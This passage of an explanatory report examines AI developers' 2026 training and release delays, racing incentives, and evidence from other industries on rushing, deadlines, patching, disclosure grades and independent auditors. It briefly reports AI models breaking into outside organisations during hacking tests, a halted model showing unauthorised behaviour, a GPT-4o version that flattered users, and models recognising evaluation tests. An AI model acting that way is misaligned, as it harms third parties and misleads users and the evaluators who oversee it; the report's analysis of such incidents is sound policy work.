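Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay. He described the delay as a way for Anthropic to hold itself to a higher safety standard, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted to improve alignment and protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this kind of work and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that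 the company had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Six weeks is a substantial delay if the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says. A company with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it. The 14-day wait sets Anthropic back much less, because the company can keep using its older models for research and safety work is exempt. It loses only two weeks of the extra help the new model would have given. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

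Anthropic can also change most of these measures. Amodei presents them as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company says it will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it alone judges that progress.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the public never saw the original November date and will not see when training starts. But Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, where a false statement can have legal consequences, so Tech Trenches believes the company did delay something.

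Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short term and sometimes does not, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice.

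#### What rivals did after each decision

| Date in 2026 | Developer | Decision | Stated reason | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Held back Mythos, with early access for partners | Let defenders repair software first | Closed part of Anthropic's lead, by Amodei's account |
| 7 and 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some work on Astra; disclosed a two-week training halt | Hugging Face attack; Astra's hacking ability | Anthropic reported pauses on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day |
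| 31 August | Anthropic | Reported a pause in riskier training environments | Improve alignment and security | OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| By mid-September | Meta | Delayed a Muse model | Safety and security | No known response to this delay |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models; halted GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety and security work; unauthorised behaviour | Google and Anthropic released new models in October and November |
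| 30 November | Anthropic | Disclosed delays to training and some releases; began a 14-day wait | Higher safety standard; better misuse filters | OpenAI called for shared standards the same day but announced no new delay |

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a weak source that reposts a news commentary. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. These releases show that OpenAI's pause did not stop its rivals from launching products. Neither company necessarily rushed to exploit the pause, since both must have started work on these models well before it.

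Public support was easier to get. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's September essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work. Google's launches that autumn don't contradict his statement, because a company can support a slower pace for everyone while keeping up with its rivals until they agree on one.

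### Whether a costly delay refutes the dilemma

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead. If these companies chose the less profitable option, they were not acting like the purely self-interested players of a prisoner's dilemma.

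But their payoffs may have changed over the summer. In the worked example, a developer gained 15 by rushing when a failure would cost it 50. If, after several break-ins, the developer thinks a rushed model would fail 30% of the time instead of 10%, while thorough testing would still reduce this to 2%, the gain from rushing falls to 5. If customers and regulators would also react so badly to another failure that it would cost the developer 100, the developer would lose 9 by rushing, so testing is the better choice whatever its rivals do. If only the cost of failure had risen, the developer would still have gained 11 by rushing.

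This explanation fits OpenAI's pauses well, because both followed serious incidents. It also suggests that restraint may fade. If a year passes without another break-in, a failure may seem less likely and less damaging, and rushing releases could become profitable again. The explanation fits Anthropic's delays less well. The company began holding Mythos back in February, before that summer's incidents, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the November delay. But Anthropic's own models had broken into three organisations by November, so the company had learned how damaging another failure might be.

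We would also expect one company to wait while others release products in a game of chicken, where the best response to a hasty rival is to hold back. We can't tell from the record whether this was a game of chicken or a prisoner's dilemma in which the waiting company acted against its own interest, because we don't know what that company thought it would lose.

In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories were working to comparable standards. Like Anthropic's statement in June that it would slow down if others verifiably did, this complaint fits a stag hunt or a repeated game better than a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The complaint would also fit a company that simply wanted to persuade governments to restrain its rivals.

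#### Other explanations for restraint

Companies may hold back to avoid stricter regulation. Berkowitz suggests publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a forced pause, and the midterm elections were less than two months away. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said otherwise people would know their appeals were an attempt to capture regulators or influence the election.

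Anthropic's delays are a partial answer to Sacks, since no law required them. Alongside the delays, the company asked for mandatory testing that would let regulators block a release, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to avoid regulation. It might do so if it expected the rules to hurt its rivals more. Fear of regulation explains September's public statements better than it explains the earlier decision to hold back Mythos, which Amodei did not defend publicly until months later.

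A share offering could make a company more or less likely to delay a release. Investors may dislike a delay, but they also dislike the risk that a product will attack someone's computers. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not sell shares that year because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its offering. Its shares began trading on 19 November, and it publicised the delay eleven days later.

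Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution. The training delay had been in the prospectus since October, so the share price probably reflected it already. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day because MSCI was adding the company to its indexes at the close of trading, according to Tech Trenches. The offering may explain when and how Anthropic publicised the delay, but it is less likely to explain the delay itself, which the company had disclosed to investors as a risk.

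The models that customers could buy also came out close together around the offering. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 appeared ten days before it, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic had continued to release new models in recent months. A company that has just released new models can delay a future training run without losing sales in the current quarter.

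OpenAI's restraint may have a less flattering explanation, which is a shortage of computing capacity. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was so high. A company in that position can use the chips from a paused training run to serve customers, so it loses less by pausing. But OpenAI also planned monitoring that would take 20% more computing power, and it has not published how it used the capacity it freed. A shortage would also make it easier to hold back a new model that needed more computing power to run.

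The remaining possibility is sincere concern. Employees resigned over safety during the summer, and company leaders would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone. Anthropic decided to move more than 100 people, including senior leaders, away from building models. This is better evidence of concern than an essay because the company loses their usual work, though it could still gain if safer models sell better or attract staff.

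These motives can coexist. A chief executive who worries about catastrophe can also want to impress regulators, and a shortage of chips may help persuade colleagues who care less about safety to accept a delay. The delays show that competition does not always force a company to release as fast as it can, but they do not show that a company would accept the same delay without a frightening incident or scrutiny.

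### Decisions that nobody reported

The record includes only decisions that became public, and delays become public more readily than rushed releases. A company can announce a delay whenever it likes, but rushed testing usually comes to light only if an employee is willing to talk. Suppose that developers rushed 30 releases and delayed 10. If outsiders learned of 80% of the delays but only 10% of the rushed releases, they would know of eight delays and three rushed releases, and would conclude that delays were much more common.

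Restraint can also go unnoticed. Outsiders can't tell that a company has delayed a release if it never announced a date. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned its training delay in October, a month before the delay made headlines, and Amodei didn't explain what the company gave up by holding back Mythos until months later.

Companies can also take months to disclose bad news. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models when it reviewed 141,000 test runs. A company that doesn't carry out such a review may not know of any break-ins to disclose.

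Much of what happens before a release is also not made public. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, told reporters that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that the companies had not always switched on their safeguards. In his view, published pre-release evaluations may not have represented how the companies actually used their models. A company could therefore use a model carelessly internally for months before testing it carefully for customers, and neither the release date nor the system card would show this.

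OpenAI appears in more of these cases than any other developer, but this doesn't mean it tests less. Many of its former employees speak to journalists, and it publishes long accounts of its own mistakes. The public record contains far less about how Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba decide when to release a model. Those companies may have had no disputes over testing, or they may have had disputes that nobody involved has discussed publicly.

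## Evidence from other industries where checking competes with speed

The record of AI releases can't show what a developer would have done without rivals, because every leading developer has rivals and makes only a few releases a year. Other fields allow better comparisons. Thousands of scientists have raced to publish the same kind of result, Los Angeles put quality grades in restaurant windows while neighbouring counties did not, and researchers in India assigned auditors to factories at random. These comparisons apply to AI only as far as the incentives are similar.

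### Scientists who race to publish first

In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the runner-up, and teams can't see how far along their rivals are. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each one on how well it fits the experimental data.

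Hill and Stein needed to identify the proteins that scientists would consider worth racing for, so they predicted how often other researchers would cite each structure in its first three years. They used only facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. This prediction, which they call the project's potential, accounts for only about 18% of the variation in citations. They measured speed as the time between collecting the data and depositing the structure, and combined three technical scores into an index of quality. The sample has 20,434 structures, each the first for its protein.

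Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. In ordinary laboratories, teams raced each other to finish about 6% of low-potential structures, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher for high-potential ones. Scientists finished high-potential structures about two and a half months sooner, out of a typical 22 months, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, most of the quality gap remained, but the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

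Important proteins might simply be harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the protein, which is a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the gap in quality by only about a tenth. A better test comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have much less reason to race. If difficulty explained the gap, their work on important proteins should be worse by the same amount. Hill and Stein's regressions imply these differences between high-potential and low-potential structures:

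| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to completion | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality (standard deviations) | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The structural-genomics groups, which had less reason to race, spent longer on important proteins, and the quality of their work fell much less. Hill and Stein prefer 0.39 as their estimate of the effect of competition, and they consider it conservative because these groups may compete a little too.

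Structures that ended up in a race were not noticeably worse than the others. Hill and Stein explain that scientists respond to the threat of a rival, which they must judge before they know whether one exists. Hill and Stein also measured that threat by comparing human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and scientists spend about two months less on them and produce structures 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This comparison assumes that human proteins differ in quality only because of competition. Hill and Stein checked that human proteins are not larger or more complex, but they could not rule out every other difference.

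They also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. The biologists expected to finish in 11 months if told that a rival team was very likely, and in 17 months if told that one was very unlikely. But those told that a rival was very likely planned only slightly less checking, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of six precautions. The drop was 5% to 10% for repeating the main experiment and running additional ones. Surveys in other sciences gave similar results, although only about 8% of the scientists contacted responded. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks. If the answers are honest, the biologists would save most of those months in ways other than dropping whole checks, such as doing each one faster or less carefully.

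This is the best evidence that racing to be first lowers quality. The archive scores every structure, yet scientists still rushed, so publishing a measure of an AI system's quality may not be enough to prevent rushing when being first brings a larger reward. Structural-genomics groups finished in about seven months on average, compared with 20 for other laboratories, largely because they seldom wrote papers. Their work was no worse, so a short testing period doesn't by itself show that an AI developer rushed.

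The size of the effect is less likely to carry over to AI. A scientist who comes second permanently loses the credit for being first, whereas an AI developer can regain the lead with its next model. But a leading AI developer can be certain that it has several rivals, while a scientist may have none.

### Drug reviewers working to a deadline

Someone checking a product may also hurry to meet a deadline. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers. In return, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months of an application, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

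*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, examined how review deadlines affected drug safety. After the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn by the manufacturer for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

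Both estimates are very imprecise because few drugs are withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio runs from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, the rate for drugs approved just before a deadline could be from just under 3% to 36%.

In a letter to the same journal, FDA staff said that the dataset contained errors and that they found no significant difference using the agency's own records. Carpenter and colleagues corrected their data and stood by their conclusion, but the original odds ratios are best treated as approximate. In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues published a fuller analysis, which again linked approvals just before a deadline to more withdrawals and safety warnings.

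Even with perfect data, the comparison would leave some doubt about the cause. The application date sets the deadline, so the deadline doesn't depend on how dangerous the drug is, but reviewers choose when to approve the drug within that period. They may approve straightforward drugs early and argue over doubtful ones until the last weeks. The drugs approved near the deadline would then have caused more safety problems anyway. Drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline were probably at least as doubtful, which makes this explanation less convincing but doesn't rule it out.

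The FDA has no competitors and earns nothing from a drug's sales, so the study is about time pressure and not about a prisoner's dilemma. The study is still relevant to AI because a fixed launch date can have the same effect inside a company, as some of OpenAI's staff said it did before the launch of GPT-4o. Time pressure could also weaken a law that required outside approval of AI models, because the law would probably give the assessor a time limit, and the assessor might then rush the hardest cases.

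### Products that their makers can repair later

Rushing does less damage if somebody can cheaply correct the mistakes. In structural biology, later teams made up about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, but the first improved version appeared after an average of 3.1 years. The later team usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971, and it would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time. They contrast this with a survey of bird proteins, where a second scientist could add new species without redoing the first scientist's work.

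Most software can be repaired after release. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on repairing it afterwards. Once the company has written a patch (a correction that customers install), sending it to a million customers costs hardly more than sending it to one, whereas a carmaker that finds a fault has to repair each car. A larger market therefore makes software repair cheaper per customer, and a company that can repair well has more reason to release early.

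They conclude that a software company without competitors releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers would be better off getting the program sooner and having some bugs fixed later. When Arora and colleagues' 2003 working paper adds a competitor, the company whose product is worth more to customers releases earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but it also spends more on patches. So in this model, competition can produce an early, faulty release that still serves customers well.

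This result is theoretical and assumes that patches arrive and work. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2010) provides some evidence on how quickly companies repair their products. It compared flaws shared by different numbers of companies and found that the time a company took to issue a patch depended on the other companies with the same flaw, both rivals and those in other markets.

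In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that it was rational for a software company to ship a product early and get it right by the third version. Software markets often reward whoever gets established first, because customers find it costly to switch and each new user makes the product more valuable to the others. A company competing for a new market also needs other firms to write programs for its product, and strict security makes their work harder. It therefore has a reason to leave security out at first and add it once customers are locked in, and buyers don't punish this because they cannot judge security.

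Anderson also pointed out that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to find them all. Suppose a program has a million flaws, all equally hard to find. A defender who repairs 10,000 of them has a 1% chance of having repaired the one an attacker finds. Fixing bugs later may therefore work well for errors that annoy customers but poorly for flaws that somebody is trying to exploit. Anderson argued from economic theory and his knowledge of the industry, and did not measure how much companies gave up in security.

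#### Which faults in an AI model can be repaired

An AI developer can fix some faults faster than an ordinary software company can. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change it for every customer at once, without waiting for anyone to install a patch. For example, OpenAI took only days to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. But a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

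| Fault | Model on the developer's computers | Model with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour that users notice | Developer can restore the old version | Developer can publish a better version, but old copies stay in use |
| Weak safeguards against misuse | Developer can add filters or block users | Users can leave out filters and retrain the model to remove its restraints |
| Misbehaviour that nobody has noticed | No repair until somebody finds it | No repair until somebody finds it |
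| Harm already done, such as stolen data | No repair | No repair |

Hosting a model makes faults easier to repair only if somebody notices them before they do serious damage. If someone stole the weights, the developer could no longer recall the model.

In the two-developer model, quick repairs make rushing more tempting but also less harmful. If they prevent half of the harm that every failure does to the developer and its rival, the gain from rushing rises from 15 to 17, because a failure would hurt the developer less. But the gain to each developer if both test thoroughly falls from 12 to 4. If repairs prevented more than three quarters of the harm, both developers would be better off releasing quickly, and forcing them to finish every test would be wasteful unless a failure also hurt outsiders. When a developer publishes a model's weights, repairs may prevent almost none of the harm,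 so the original numbers apply. This is a reason to require more testing before a developer publishes weights than before it offers the same model as a service.

### Hygiene grades in restaurant windows

Diners can't see into a restaurant's kitchen, much as customers can't see how a developer tested its model. Inspectors in Los Angeles County were already scoring restaurants on hygiene before 1998, but few diners knew the results. That year, restaurants began to display a card with a grade, usually A, B or C, based on their latest inspection. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effect of the cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Cities within the county adopted the cards at different times, so Jin and Leslie could compare restaurants that had to display them with those that did not yet have to.

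Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared, and customers began to respond to the grades. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A, hardly changed at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Jin and Leslie also compared hospital records in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and found that admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by 20%. They concluded that diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole improvement, and that restaurants themselves had become cleaner.

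The finding on illness has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) with more hospital data and new records of reported illnesses. They found that Jin and Leslie had mistaken the end of a salmonella outbreak for an effect of the cards. The outbreak, the largest of its kind in Southern California's history, had begun before Los Angeles introduced the cards. As it faded, illness also fell in other Southern Californian counties, none of which had changed how they graded restaurants.

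The remaining evidence is the higher inspection scores and the change in revenue. The scores are weaker evidence than they look, because inspectors may be reluctant to deny a restaurant an A by a point or two once the grade affects its income. Ho (2012) found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego, which had used grades for much longer, received an A, so the grade gave diners almost no information, like the certificate in Lizzeri's model. A television report on dirty kitchens had also alarmed the public shortly before the Los Angeles cards appeared, so diners and restaurants may have been responding partly to that.

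The revenue figures are encouraging for AI because they suggest that customers will use a simple grade if they see it when they choose, and a letter in the window is much easier to use than a long system card. But a restaurant inspector can see dirt directly, whereas an AI evaluator relies on tests that a model may recognise, so developers could raise their grades without making their models safer in use. The dispute over illness shows that higher scores should not count as success until someone has found a fall in actual harm. It took 16 years to find the mistake in the hospital result, even with other counties for comparison.

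### Auditors whom the polluter doesn't pay

The strongest evidence on a remedy comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), a study in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, as AI developers now do with most of their evaluators.

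Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians checked the auditors' work by repeating a sample of the measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

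Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

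Because the researchers chose the factories at random, the new system is almost certainly the cause. But they introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each part contributed. A reform that changed only who pays might achieve much less.

AI evaluators have few clients and can hardly afford to lose one. Random assignment would help, because an auditor that clients can't choose or dismiss loses no business by writing a critical report, and even a small chance of being caught is then enough to keep it honest. This holds only if the auditor has no other business with the client, so random assignment would not remove the concern about Accenture's wider partnership with Anthropic. Anthropic's long-term aim of pooled or government funding would bring it closer to the Gujarat system, but to match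 it Anthropic would also have to give up choosing the evaluator.

Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in AI evaluation. When a second technician measures smoke from the same chimney, the new reading shows whether the first was right. A second AI evaluator can rerun the first one's tests to check whether it reported the results honestly, but neither may know whether the tests detect misalignment. The Gujarat reform made auditors report what they had found, which could help only because people already knew how to measure smoke.

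### Where AI differs most

The studies support the claim that people check less carefully when they fear coming second or are close to a deadline. They give much less support to the stronger claim that this makes everyone worse off, because Arora and colleagues show that an early, faulty release can be better for customers when repair is cheap. As a remedy, changing who chooses, pays and checks the auditor has better evidence than showing grades to customers.

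The small number of AI companies makes these remedies harder to test. Hill and Stein studied thousands of structures, and Duflo and colleagues studied hundreds of factories. If a regulator put three of six AI developers under a new system and left the other three under the old one, it could not separate the effect of the system from differences between the companies. It could learn more by randomly assigning evaluators to individual releases, since the industry makes dozens a year, but a company's experience with one release would influence how it handled the next.

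AI companies also release products much faster than researchers finished protein structures, which typically took more than a year. Researchers who spent two and a half months less on a structure still had most of that time, but the same cut could remove an AI model's whole testing period. Fast releases limit some of the damage because a developer may replace a faulty model within months, whereas a poor protein structure often remained the best available for years. But fast releases also leave less time to discover a model's faults before the next one arrives with its own.

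The last difference is who gets hurt. Diners risk their own health, so they have a reason to look at a restaurant's grade. A factory's customers don't breathe its smoke, and the reform in Gujarat relied instead on auditors who reported to a regulator that could fine a factory or shut it down. An AI model that gives its user bad advice is more like the restaurant, and one that helps someone attack a hospital's computers is more like the factory. Grades may persuade customers to avoid the first kind of model, but the people at risk from the second may never have chosen a model.
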